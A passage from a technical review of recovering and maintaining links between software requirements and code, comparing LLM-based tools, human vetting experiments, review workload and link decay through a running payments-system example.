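A company can train a model to find missing links if it already has hundreds of reliable ones, but not if it has none. Guo, Cheng and Cleland-Huang acknowledged that, for this reason, their network could not be used in an entirely new field. Companies in regulated industries do have links, but they often keep them private, as the owner of the train-control documents did.

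Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability*, used large language models to expand a small set of known links. For each link, they had a model write new code from the requirement and a new requirement from the original code, so each link could yield two more. From the payout file, the model might write "large payouts must wait for approval", from which the recovery tool would learn to associate payouts with approvals.

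On four public datasets, the invented pairs improved the performance of an existing BERT-based method by up to 26.66%. The researchers then replaced the part of the model that reads the texts with one that could handle longer files, for a total F1 gain of up to 28.59%. The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice among leading language models.

These are the largest gains, not typical ones, and the method still needs genuine links to start from. It may also only partly close the vocabulary gap, because a language model that reads R7 before writing code will tend to reuse the word "refund", which may make many of the invented pairs easier to match than real ones. Generating requirements from code has a similar weakness, since a requirement written from the payout file will probably contain "payout" rather than the finance department's word.

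### Why prompting replaced training

By 2025 a company could recover links without training a model. Zou and colleagues took the same kinds of evidence that they had built into their graph model, including calls between files, and put them into a prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's average F1 was 8.84% higher than HGNNLink's, while the graph model's was 3.68% higher. Prompting a general-purpose model this way is most valuable to companies that have no links to train on.

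Word matching can still help as a first filter. Guo and colleagues warned in a 2024 chapter that discussing hundreds of links with a language model would take too much time and money. That is less of an obstacle now that tools can send the questions automatically, but large systems have millions of possible pairs. A program can quickly score all of them by word matching and send only the best to the language model. In the payments system, this filter would send the retry, which scored 0.60, but would probably drop the payout file, which scored 0.03, even though the model could have recognised it.

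## Recovering missing links with large language models

If a filter drops the payout file, the language model never reads it, so no later step can recover it. Banerjee and colleagues measured how many true links a well-known tool loses this way. They then removed the filter and let GPT-5 read all the code at once. GPT-5 found many more of the true links, but it could also produce several times as many candidate links to check.

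### Retrieving 20 files for each requirement

They started from LiSSA, a tool that Fuchß and colleagues presented in 2025. LiSSA filters files by comparing embeddings instead of counting shared words, with one embedding for each whole requirement or file rather than one for each word. For each requirement, it picks the 20 files with the most similar embeddings. It then shows a language model the requirement with one of these files at a time, and asks whether there is a trace link between the two and why. For the payments system, this means 50 × 20 = 1,000 questions instead of 10,000.

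This method is more likely than word matching to find the payout file, because an embedding model will probably treat "payout" and "refund" as close in meaning. If the file is among the 20, the language model can read it and recognise part of R7.

In *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, Hey and Frattini (2026) compared LiSSA with word matching on eTour and on iTrust, a healthcare system. LiSSA's F2 was 0.633 on eTour, against 0.448 for word matching, and 0.360 on iTrust, against 0.223. LiSSA's advantage is probably larger than these scores suggest, because Hey and Frattini used the correct answers to choose the best cut-off for word matching.

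### How retrieval limits recall

Banerjee and colleagues counted how many true links were still within reach after LiSSA had picked its 20 files.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Code files | True links | True links within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 58 | 116 | 308 | 248 (80.5%) |
| iTrust (healthcare) | 131 | 226 | 286 | 152 (53.1%) |
| Dronology (drone control) | 57 | 184 | 393 | 176 (44.8%) |

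On average, LiSSA's filter keeps 59.5% of the true links, so LiSSA's average recall could not exceed this even if the language model judged every pair correctly. At that rate, the filter would discard about 121 of the 300 true links in the payments system before they reached the model.

Retrieval-based tools miss some links because the relevant code is a small part of a large file. In eTour's use case for leaving feedback, they find only two of the six linked files, both of which use wording similar to the use case's. One of the files they miss has 281 lines, of which only 30 check the data about a visit. The embedding represents the whole file, so it mostly reflects the other 251 lines.

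LiSSA's filter also loses links because it always keeps 20 files for each requirement. One Dronology requirement has 76 linked files, so at least 56 of the 217 links that the filter loses on Dronology would be lost even with a perfect embedding.

Better retrieval has helped only a little so far. Klemens (2025), in *On the Impact of Context on Automated Requirements-to-Code Traceability Link Recovery*, had a language model summarise each class in plain English before embedding it, embedded methods separately, and combined each file's score with the scores of code that calls it or that it calls. No combination of these changes worked best on every project. With 20 items retrieved per requirement, the best combination for iTrust left recall almost unchanged, at 53.5%. The best one for eTour raised precision from 21.6% to 32.9%, but recall fell from 81.5% to 67.5%.

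### Giving the model the whole repository

Language models released since 2025 can often read much more text at once than earlier ones. eTour has about 12,400 lines of code and iTrust about 14,600, few enough for GPT-5 to read in one go. Banerjee and colleagues tried three designs that use this capacity.

In the simplest design, GPT-5 receives one requirement and every code file, and lists the files it would link to the requirement. This design was run with two prompts. The conservative prompt, taken from LiSSA, asks for the links and the reasons for them. The recall prompt adds one instruction, to maximize recall and "prefer false positives over false negatives".

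Another design adds a critic to check the list that GPT-5 makes with the recall prompt. The critic, a second copy of the model, looks for files that don't belong and explains why, and a third copy decides on the final list. This design can remove the monthly refund report from R7's list, but it won't recover the payout file if the first copy missed it.

The debate design can recover such a file. One copy of GPT-5 lists the files that should be linked to the requirement, and another lists those that should not. Each then examines the other's list and argues for changes, and a judge decides. The judge's prompt includes both lists and the arguments but not the code, so a debater that misdescribes a file could mislead the judge. A debate also takes five prompts per requirement instead of one, and at least two of them contain the whole repository.

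In one iTrust use case, a debate found more of the linked files than a single reader did. A healthcare professional views a lab procedure, with the names of the patient and the technician. The procedure's record stores only their identification numbers, so the program must look up the names elsewhere. One of the six linked files, AuthDAO, contains the method that returns a user's name, but its documentation describes it as authentication code and never mentions lab procedures. With the conservative prompt, the single reader found one of the six files, and the debate found three, including AuthDAO. With the recall prompt, the debate found a fourth, but its list grew from 8 files to 16.

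In 12 of the 55 iTrust use cases that Banerjee and colleagues examined by hand, the debate found links that the single reader had missed. Across all of iTrust, with the conservative prompt, the debate proposed 29 more true links than the single reader, but also 255 more wrong ones.

### What this means for the payments system

The next table gives the average results on the three benchmarks, all with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The last two columns apply these averages to the payments system. For example, LiSSA with the conservative prompt would find 42.3% of the 300 true links, or 127. Since 43.6% of its candidates are correct, it would propose 127 / 0.436 = 291 candidates.

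| Design | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 | Candidates to check | True links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Conservative | 43.6% | 42.3% | 0.415 | 291 | 173 |
| LiSSA | Recall | 30.2% | 55.1% | 0.466 | 547 | 135 |
| Whole-repository reader | Conservative | 43.5% | 50.4% | 0.468 | 348 | 149 |
| Whole-repository reader | Recall | 17.8% | 80.9% | 0.463 | 1,364 | 57 |
| Reader with critic | Recall | 26.9% | 66.5% | 0.494 | 742 | 100 |
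| Debate | Conservative | 35.8% | 60.2% | 0.508 | 504 | 119 |
| Debate | Recall | 24.5% | 71.0% | 0.495 | 869 | 87 |

The paper's headline comparison is between LiSSA's recall of 42.3% with a conservative prompt and the whole-repository reader's 80.9% with a recall prompt, which tells the model to propose more links. Reading the whole repository raised recall by only about eight percentage points, at almost the same precision, when both systems used the conservative prompt, and by nearly 26 points when both used the recall prompt. LiSSA reached 55.1% with the recall prompt, close to its limit of 59.5%. The recall prompt therefore helps much more when the model can see all the files.

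F2 hardly distinguishes the designs. LiSSA and the whole-repository reader score almost the same with the recall prompt, yet one leaves 547 candidates and 135 missed links and the other 1,364 and 57. The debate with the conservative prompt has the highest F2, but only by 0.013 over the debate with the recall prompt. The paper reports a single set of results for each design, and GPT-5's answers can vary between runs, so a lead that small may not recur.

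A company would do better to ask how much extra checking it will accept for each additional true link. Moving from LiSSA with the conservative prompt to the debate with the same prompt adds 213 candidates and yields 54 more true links, or about four candidates per additional link. Moving from the debate with the recall prompt to the whole-repository reader adds about 495 candidates and yields 30 more true links, or roughly 17 per additional link. A company that makes infusion pumps might well accept that rate, but one that only wants to help its developers find their way around the code probably would not.

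Banerjee and colleagues prefer the debate with the recall prompt as the best compromise between checking work and missed links. That is reasonable for someone who values recall, but the results differ a lot between systems. If it performed as it did on Dronology, this design would miss about half of the 300 links in the payments system. The whole-repository reader with the recall prompt would produce about 1,110 candidates at its eTour rates and about 2,220 at its iTrust rates. The iTrust figure is probably too high for the payments system, where 3% of possible pairs are true links, compared with 1% in iTrust.

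None of the designs comes close to supporting a claim of coverage. Even the design with the highest recall misses 57 links, and its output does not show which ones.

### A requirement with 76 linked files

RE77, the Dronology requirement with 76 linked files, states that each waypoint (a point on a drone's route) "shall be specified using coordinates that include longitude latitude and altitude". This is a rule about data that much of the program depends on. A similar rule in the payments system might be that every amount must be stored in cents.

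With the conservative prompt, the whole-repository reader linked RE77 to two files. One defines a waypoint, and the other defines a coordinate, which its documentation describes as a position given by latitude, longitude and altitude. Both links are correct, so precision was 100%. But the reader missed 74 of the 76 files it should have linked, so recall was 2.6%.

Many of the missed files use coordinates without describing waypoints. One file commands a drone to fly somewhere and splits a coordinate into three numbers, but its documentation doesn't mention waypoints. Another simulates a drone and sets its position from a latitude, a longitude and an altitude. An engineer who changed how the system stores waypoints could easily break both files, and the two recovered links wouldn't lead her to either one.

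The recall prompt raised the number of correct files to 28, including the two just described. It also returned about 25 files that the benchmark does not link to RE77, and it still missed 48 correct files. LiSSA could not have found more than 20 with any prompt.

Some of the remaining misses may be faults in the benchmark. One of the 48 files is called DummyLockObject, a name with no obvious connection to waypoints. Labeling such a file for the benchmark required deciding how indirect a connection could be and still count as a link. GPT-5's prompts did not specify that limit.

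RE77 also has a large effect on the Dronology results because it accounts for 76 of the 393 true links. Without it, the reader's recall would rise from 25.7% to 31.2% with the conservative prompt and from 69.7% to 77.6% with the recall prompt. A company should look at results for individual requirements as well as the average, because a few rules that apply everywhere can account for many of the missing links. Searching the code for the relevant data type may be an easier way to trace those rules.

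### How the wording of requirements matters

Banerjee and colleagues read the requirements and their linked files to explain why the designs did better on some systems than others. eTour's use cases often use the same terms as its code, which suits LiSSA. But the original project was in Italian, and some of the code comments remain untranslated, while at least one translation reverses the meaning. These flaws are a bigger problem for a model that reads comments to work out what the code does.

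iTrust is the other way round. Its requirements are short fragments of use cases that often leave out who is acting, but 216 of its 226 classes have explanatory comments. With the conservative prompt, reading the whole repository raised recall there from 47.9% to 64.3%. This explanation fits the results, but it comes from reading examples after the event, and the three systems differ in many other ways.

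Hey and Frattini tested the effect of requirements quality more systematically. They looked for 28 kinds of defect in the 189 use case descriptions of eTour and iTrust, then used a statistical model to estimate how each affected five recovery methods, including LiSSA with GPT-4o. Twelve defects were too rare or too unevenly spread to analyse. Thirteen of the other 16 had at least a weak effect on precision, recall or an F-score.

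Long steps, negative statements, pronouns that refer to earlier text, and sentences that begin without naming who or what acts tended to make links harder to recover. Suppose another requirement in the payments system reads "It also applies to partial refunds." A tool that handles one requirement at a time cannot determine that "it" means the second approval. Replacing the pronoun takes almost no effort and also helps human readers.

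Requirements that describe the system's internals, a supposed defect, were slightly easier to trace, probably because they share terms with the code. A company still shouldn't put method names into R7 just to help a recovery tool, because naming a method restricts how developers can build the system.

One of the study's larger effects was that precision was higher for use cases with many linked files, by about 0.2 between the extremes. But LiSSA's filter returns 20 files whether a use case has one linked file or twelve, so precision is bound to be higher for a use case with twelve, as Hey and Frattini point out. They also counted linked files using the benchmark's links, so any links missing from the benchmark would distort the result.

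### How the wording of the question matters

The prompts in these experiments ask about a "traceability link" without defining one. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, found that such wording makes a large difference. Their study linked requirements to design descriptions and regulations, and use cases to test cases and interaction diagrams, but it did not cover code.

When asked whether a requirement and a design description were linked, GPT-4o mini tended to answer yes if the two were related at all. Adding one word to the prompt, to ask whether the design "directly" fulfils the requirement, raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49, and recall stayed at 0.56. The same approach would suit R7, since the automatic retry is related to R7 but does not fulfil it.

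A prompt that works for one model may fail with another. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, rejected almost every pair when the prompt contained the word "directly", and scored an F2 of 0.07. It scored 0.40 with a prompt written for it. Several larger models did about equally well with either prompt.

Testing a prompt on the examples used to develop it can also make it look better than it is. The final prompt for GPT-4o mini had an F2 of 0.70 on the pairs used to compare prompts, but only 0.57 on new pairs. Adding two worked examples, one linked pair and one unlinked, raised the score on the new pairs to 0.68. For interaction diagrams, however, adding worked examples lowered F2 from 0.88 to 0.82.

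TraceLLM was tested only on links between documents, where its final F2 scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.83. The best design for recovering links to code scored 0.508, but it was also tested on different systems, so the gap is not evidence that TraceLLM would recover links to code better.

### R2Code and its unusually high scores

To link requirements to code, *R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model break each requirement down into its purpose, actions, conditions and outputs, and break each piece of code down in a corresponding way. For R7, the action would be approving a refund, and a condition would be that the refund exceeds 500 euros. The model scores how well the parts match, then explains the proposed link, checks the explanation and adjusts the score.

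The last check is weaker than it appears, because the model compares the explanation with the requirement but not with the code. Suppose the model proposes a link between R7 and the retry, and explains that the code checks that a refund has a second approval before sending it. This explanation would pass because it matches R7, even though the retry doesn't check for a second approval.

Using DeepSeek-V3.1, R2Code reached a precision of 75.6% and a recall of 70.5% on iTrust. These figures are far higher than any in the table above, but they come from a different version of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues list 335 requirements, 1,818 pieces of code and 1,156 true links for iTrust, while Banerjee and colleagues list 131, 226 and 286. The task also seems to have been much easier, since plain word matching reached an F1 of 0.593 in the R2Code experiment but only 0.217 in Hey and Frattini's,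 even though they had tuned their cut-off.

The R2Code results are also inconsistent. With 1,156 true links, a recall of 70.5% means about 815 correct proposals, but the paper counts 1,156 in its cost figures, which would be every true link. Matching a requirement part by part is sensible and may help a reviewer see which condition of R7 the code leaves out. The scores should not be used to choose R2Code over another tool until somebody has run both on the same data.

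### An agent that searches for itself

Most companies with a coding agent could ask it to find the code for R7. The agent would search the repository and open the files that seemed relevant, so it would not need a fixed list of 20 files or a prompt that contains everything. This is also the obvious approach for systems too large to fit in one prompt.

Klemens built such an agent with GPT-4o mini. It received the requirement and the names of all the classes, and it could search the code for a word, read a class or look up which other classes used it. On five sets of requirements, recall was only 10% to 29% and precision was 15% to 73%. The agent did about as well or better when it could only open files.

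The records of the agent's searches suggest two reasons. Around three quarters of its word searches found nothing, because it had to guess a term the programmers had used. It also returned about three classes per requirement on every system, however many were correct. Klemens suspects that it was copying the prompt's example answer, which contained three classes.

These percentages are a poor guide to how well current agents would do, because GPT-4o mini was a small model from 2024 and coding agents have since become much better at searching repositories. The tendency to stop early is still worth testing for, as an agent that finds the approval check may treat R7 as done and never look for the payout file.

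### How far to trust the benchmarks

The studies discussed here used models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models will probably judge individual files better, but that does not guarantee higher recall. When Banerjee and colleagues rebuilt LiSSA with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o, it accepted fewer links on eTour, where precision rose from 40.9% to 53.8% but recall fell from 73.4% to 54.9%. On iTrust, both figures improved. A company that switches to a new model should measure recall again.

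Their comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 on Dronology is less reliable. The GPT-4o figures match those that Klemens reports for a larger version of the benchmark, with 99 requirements and 587 true links, while the GPT-5 figures come from a version with 57 requirements and 393 true links. Results on benchmarks with the same name are comparable only if the numbers of requirements, files and links also match.

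Klemens points out that the available systems are small and mostly academic, and their small size probably makes the scores too high. LiSSA's 20 files are 17% of the files in eTour but would be 0.4% of a system with 5,000 files, so its filter would probably lose even more. Precision would probably fall too, because there would be more wrong files to choose from. Beyond a certain size, the whole-repository designs need a filter to work at all.

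All three systems that Banerjee and colleagues used are written in Java, where a file usually holds one main class with a descriptive name. This makes it easier to link whole files. Scores may be lower in languages where programmers often put many unrelated functions in the same file.

Training data could also make the scores too high. Researchers have used these public benchmarks for years, so GPT-5 may have seen the code during training, and perhaps the correct links. Some of its answers would then come from memory, which would not help with a company's private code. Word matching can't benefit from this exposure, so the results would also exaggerate the advantage of language models over older methods.

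Errors in the ground truth can raise or lower a tool's scores. For eTour's feedback use case, the correct answers include IDBVisitBC, a file that declares the operations for storing feedback, but not DBVisitBC, whose name suggests that it implements them. GPT-5 proposed both files, and DBVisitBC counted as a mistake. Missing links of this kind make a tool's precision look worse than it is. In iTrust, 26 of the 131 requirements have no links in the ground truth, so every file a tool proposes for them counts as wrong, even if the code does implement some of those requirements.

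How missing links affect measured recall depends on which ones are missing. If the benchmark omits mainly indirect links, the remaining ones are easier to find, and measured recall will be too high. Measured recall will be too low if the benchmark includes links that hardly anybody would accept, as may have happened with RE77.

No coding agent wrote any of the three systems, and the effect of this is the hardest to predict. Agents often write many comments, which should help a model that reads the whole repository, so recall may be higher on agent-written code than in these experiments. But, as with word matching, familiar terms around the retry could make a wrong link to R7 more likely.

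The benchmarks can't measure how often that happens, because they link requirements to whole files and so don't separate the retry from an approval check in the same file. To find out how a tool treats unrequested code, a company would have to build its own test from agent-written code, with requirements linked to individual methods and some methods that no requirement calls for.

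## Having people check proposed links

The debate design would leave the payments company with 869 candidate links, about 656 of them wrong. Researchers who favour recall accept this many errors because they expect a person to vet the candidates, which means accepting or rejecting each one and adding links that the tool missed. Alturayeif and colleagues, for instance, present TraceLLM as a tool for workflows in which analysts review the candidates.

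A perfect checker who only removed wrong candidates would leave the company with 213 correct links and 87 missing. Real checkers do considerably worse.

### What students did with good and bad candidates

Most of the evidence comes from an exercise that Alex Dekhtyar, Jane Huffman Hayes and their colleagues have run several times. Students received the 32 requirements and 17 tests of ChangeStyle, a small program that formats Java code, with a set of candidate links between them. They had about an hour to correct the links. The researchers had agreed on 23 true links among the 544 possible pairs, and they chose the precision and recall of each student's starting set.

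David Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and Hayes published the first results in 2010, from 26 students at two universities. Students with the least accurate sets of links improved them most, while those with the best sets tended to make them slightly worse. The researchers had assumed that people would improve the links, as they recall in the workshop report by Antoniol and colleagues.

*On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, 2011) analysed the results of 84 students, including the first 26. Of the 84, 46 used a tracing tool and 38 worked on paper, but the choice of method made no significant difference. The table shows each group's averages before and after vetting, with 50% as the boundary between low and high.

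| Starting set | Students | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% | 0.29 → 0.64 |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% | 0.40 → 0.51 |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% | 0.72 → 0.65 |

On average, a good set of proposed links that nobody had changed scored higher than any group's finished work. Results varied widely within each group, so some students probably did improve a good set.

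Students tended to finish at a similar level wherever they started, as Cuddeback (2010), in *Automated Requirements Traceability*, had already noticed among the first 33 students. Those who started above that level would therefore get worse, while those who started below it would improve. This is a simpler explanation than that good candidates mislead people. The students seem to have largely replaced the tool's judgement with their own.

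The students also had a good sense of how many true links there should be, so those with long lists may have cut them until the length seemed right, losing some correct links. This would have brought precision and recall closer together, because the two are equal when a set has the right number of links.

The debate's candidates, with 24.5% precision and 71.0% recall, most resemble the second row of the table. If the company's checkers finished with the same precision and recall as those 26 students, the trace record would contain about 345 links, 162 of them wrong, and would be missing 117 of the 300 true links. Vetting would have removed three quarters of the wrong candidates but also reduced the number of correct links by 30.

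This is only a rough guide, because the students linked requirements to tests, not code, and earned the same course credit however well they did. Professionals who know the payments system might do better, although they would have to read much longer files. Some of the students' "mistakes" may also have been reasonable disagreements with the researchers about what counts as a link.

Experience and confidence did not predict better results, but all the participants were students, so their experience may not have varied enough to show an effect. More checking, however, was associated with a drop in recall. The 14 students who reported checking all or nearly all of their candidates rejected many true links, and their recall fell by 24 percentage points on average. Among the 62 who reported less checking, it rose by 5 points. Most of the 14 had started with high recall and so had more to lose,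 but the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the starting set.

None of the 84 students recovered exactly the right set of links, although each true link was found by at least one student. Later analysis showed that many students had accepted the same false links. A second checker should therefore help catch links that one person overlooks, but be less help with false links that look convincing to almost everyone.

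Having candidate links is still better than having none. Borg and Pfahl (2011), in *Do Better IR Tools Improve the Accuracy of Engineers’ Traceability Recovery?*, describe an experiment in which students with a tool finished faster and found more true links than students working by hand, though with lower precision. In another experiment, tool users were faster and more accurate. Borg and Pfahl's own pilot gave eight researchers candidate lists of better or worse quality. The better lists seemed to lead to more precise answers, but eight people were too few to be sure, and most of them ran out of time.

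### Slow decisions and second thoughts

A small study of students' activity logs had suggested that people tend to be wrong when they take unusually long to decide on a link or reverse an earlier decision. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2018) describes a tracing tool that showed a warning when either happened, and reports a test of it on the ChangeStyle exercise. Nine students who received warnings averaged 96% recall and 15.6% precision, compared with 77.6% and 8.3% for five who did not. The warned students took 82 minutes, seven more than the others.

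The comparison is weak because many more students dropped out of the group without warnings, although the groups started at the same size. Even with warnings, more than five-sixths of the links in the final records were wrong. Precision was far lower than in the 2011 results for the same exercise, so checkers don't always finish at the level Cuddeback observed.

Chitre and colleagues ask whether people might trace best by fast, intuitive judgement. But difficult links take longer to judge and are easier to get wrong, so difficulty may explain both the slowness and the errors. A company could have the tool send slow or reversed decisions to a second person instead of hurrying its checkers.

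Some of the hesitation may come from missing information. In *Vetting automatically generated trace links*, Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (2018) interviewed ten practitioners, who wanted to see the linked items, the project's rules about what may link to what, and information from the tracing algorithm. In an experiment with 33 participants, the content of the linked items was more useful than information about their context. Someone checking a link to R7 should therefore first see the full requirement next to the code.

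### How long the checking takes

Assuming each candidate link takes three minutes to check, checking all 869 would take 43 hours, including 33 hours on incorrect ones. Participants in an experiment by Liu and colleagues needed only 1 to 1.5 minutes per link, which would reduce the total to between 14 and 22 hours, but they were comparing written statements, not code files.

The company must keep checking candidates if agents keep changing the code. If agents change ten of the 200 files every working day, someone has to recheck about 43 candidates a day. This takes a little over two hours a day, or another 43 hours every four weeks. If the agents change 40 files a day, checking takes nearly nine hours a day, and one person can no longer keep up.

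People may refuse to check proposed links. *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) cites interviews by Ruiz and colleagues, which found that false candidate links discouraged practitioners from using automated tracing.

Reviewers also have less time to spare than they used to. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests eventually grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

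The company coped mainly by handing review over to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still received an approval without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

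Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, so this measure detected no sudden drop in quality. But it would not detect wrong trace links. A wrong link from R7 to the retry doesn't make the program fail, so nobody would undo a change because of it. If the payments company adds a "links confirmed" box to its normal code review, many reviewers will probably tick it without opening the requirement.

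He and colleagues studied a single company that gave its developers AI tools without spending limits, so reviewers elsewhere may face less pressure. Still, a vetting plan should include hours set aside for the work.

### How reviewers read code with an AI label

Labelling code as AI-written might make reviewers more careful. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) by tracking the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw each passage with a label and others saw it without one, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

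Participants looked at labelled code for longer. They spent about 15 extra seconds on one 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. Many said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed them reading it at the same level of detail. People's eyes make shorter jumps between stops when they read closely, and the length of participants' jumps did not change.

The researchers planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. The participants' use of the prompt is more informative about trace links. Fourteen of the 32 used it in their review, and seven of these treated it at least partly as a requirement, looking back and forth to check whether the code did what the prompt specified. Vetting depends on this comparison, and most of these experienced people did not make it without being asked.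 A vetting tool should therefore ask the reviewer directly whether the requirement calls for this code.

Labels on a patch can influence reviewers without their noticing. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had 37 students review six Java patches with labels that varied the patch's priority and its author's seniority. The students rated high-priority patches as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality, and the students did not report that priority had influenced them. Priority did not change whether they accepted a patch. The experiment did not involve trace links, but it is a reason to be careful about putting "95% confident" beside a proposed link before the checker has read it.

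### Choosing what people check

Checking every link makes sense when the record is small and stable, or when someone may later need to know who accepted each link. A manufacturer of infusion pumps might reasonably spend 43 hours on it. But the ChangeStyle results suggest that the outcome may still be wrong even after a person has seen every link. The company should keep rejected links so that a second person can restore any that the first rejected by mistake.

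Reviewers can spend the same hours on the riskiest requirements. If ten of the 50 requirements concern the movement of money, and each has an average number of candidate links, there are about 174 links to check. Two people could each check all of them in under nine hours and then discuss their disagreements. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

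The choice of which links people check should depend on the code as well as the requirement. For example, a proposed link from a harmless reporting requirement to the refunds file should be checked because the code in that file handles refunds. The record should also mark the remaining links as unchecked, or readers will assume somebody has accepted them.

It takes less of people's time to check only the candidate links where the model's confidence score is lowest. This works only if the model's high-confidence answers tend to be right. If the model gave a wrong answer about the retry a high score, no one would check that link. The 2026 study of industrial settings cites earlier work showing that the reliability of confidence scores varies with the model, the dataset and especially the wording of the prompt, so a company would have to test the scores on its own links first.

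Explanations can help people judge links in a field they don't know. Liu and colleagues gave eight graduate students 30 proposed links, 18 correct and 12 incorrect, with explanations for half of them. The explanations defined technical terms and showed how terms in the two texts were related. The students judged the explained links significantly more accurately, and often chose "don't know" for the others.

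But Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can improve even when people accept more false links. Suppose that, without explanations, checkers accept 9 of 18 correct links and 4 of 12 false ones. They judge 17 of the 30 links correctly. With explanations, they accept 16 of the correct links and 7 of the false ones. They judge 21 links correctly, but accept three more false ones.

This danger is probably greater with language models, which can generate arguments for a link as well as definitions of terms. A model could write that the retry "ensures that approved refunds reach the customer", and a tired checker might accept the link to R7 because the sentence is true. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) had people rate the quality of such explanations, but a good rating doesn't show that an explanation improves decisions. It would be safer to show the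 checker definitions and the relevant lines of code, and the model's argument only after they have recorded a decision.

The remaining option is to have a second model filter the candidates before a person checks them. In Banerjee and colleagues' results, adding a critic to the whole-repository reader would cut the payments system's candidates from 1,364 to 742. At three minutes per candidate, that would save 31 hours of checking, but it would also lose 43 true links.

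The second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. If it wrongly accepted 10% of false links, and its errors were independent of the first model's, it would accept about 66 of the debate's 656 wrong candidates. The true number is likely to be higher. The first model has already accepted all 656, often because the code uses the requirement's vocabulary, and the second may well accept them for the same reason.

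Indirect evidence from scientific peer review indicates that a second model adds less of a fresh view than a second person would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of comparisons, against 3.4% for human reviewers. This does not measure shared errors, since two reviewers can agree because they are both right.

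A second model from a different developer may reduce the overlap, and the model that wrote the code is a poor choice for judging its links. The company can also limit the damage by using the second model to sort the candidates instead of deleting them. Checkers would start with the candidates both models accept, then check a random sample of those the second model rejects. If the sample contains many true links, the filter is too strict.

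## Keeping links correct as code and requirements change

When a person confirms a link, the confirmation applies to the versions of the requirement and code that she read. Later changes to either can make the link wrong without changing the record. This is link decay, and coding agents probably speed it up because they change code faster than people do. Guo and colleagues observe that researchers have published far fewer methods for maintaining links than for recovering them.

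### Changes that break a link

Suppose the payments company's record links R7, the rule about a second approval, to the refunds file. While tidying up the code, an agent moves the approval check to a new file. The refunds file still exists and still handles refunds, so the link looks correct even though it now points to the wrong file.

| Change | Effect on the link from R7 to the refunds file | Does an error appear? |
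|---|---|---|
| An agent renames the file or merges it into another | The link points to nothing | Yes, if a program checks that linked files exist |
| An agent moves the approval check elsewhere | The link points to the wrong file | No |
| An agent splits the check between two files | The link leads to only part of the check | No |
| An agent reuses the code for another purpose | The link points to code that no longer concerns R7 | No |
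| Someone lowers R7's limit to 300 euros | The link is still relevant, but the code no longer satisfies R7 | Only if a program compares dates or someone updates the tests |
| Someone moves part of R7 into a new requirement | The new requirement has no link | Yes, as an empty row in the matrix |
| Someone withdraws R7 | The link cites a requirement that no longer exists | Yes, if a program checks the identifiers |
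| A developer squashes or rebases the history | A link to a file survives, but a link to a commit may not | Usually only when somebody follows the link |

The last row covers squashing and rebasing, two common ways to tidy a Git history. Squashing combines several commits into one, and rebasing recreates commits with new identifiers, so a record that cites the old identifiers may no longer lead to a commit.

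If one end of a link disappears, an error usually appears, so the link wastes the reader's time but she knows it is broken. An outdated link is more likely to mislead readers when both ends still exist, because a program that checks only for missing files and identifiers won't flag it.

How a company stores its links affects which changes make them wrong. A citation in a comment moves with its function, while the same move would break an entry in a matrix. But if an agent copies the function to build something else, the citation is copied too. A compiler that checks requirement identifiers detects references to a withdrawn requirement, but not code whose purpose has changed.

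Sometimes a link connects the right items but has the wrong type. Guo and colleagues give the example of a requirement that mentioned another requirement and was then rewritten as a more detailed version of it.

### How fast links decay

Small losses add up over many releases. Assume that 3% of the correct links break at each release and nobody repairs them. The share that survives 20 releases is:

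0.97²⁰ = 0.54

Of the payments system's 300 links, about 163 would still be correct. The record would still have 300 entries, so its precision would fall from 100% to 54%. If each release also created nine new true links that nobody recorded, and each broken link had a correct replacement somewhere in the code, there would be 480 true links by the end and recall would be 34%. Repairing half of the broken links at each release would raise the share of original links still correct at the end from 54% to about 74%.

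The 3% is only an assumption. No published study seems to have measured how fast links between requirements and code decay in practice. The rate is unlikely to be constant, since links to frequently edited code will tend to break first. A company could estimate its own rate by rechecking a random sample of links that someone confirmed 12 releases ago. If 80 of 100 were still correct, the average loss would be about 1.8% per release.

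In a related study, *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents break requirements that their code used to meet. They gave 12 models 61 programming tasks. Each task added requirements to an existing program in two to eight stages, and tests checked the earlier requirements again after later changes. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check.

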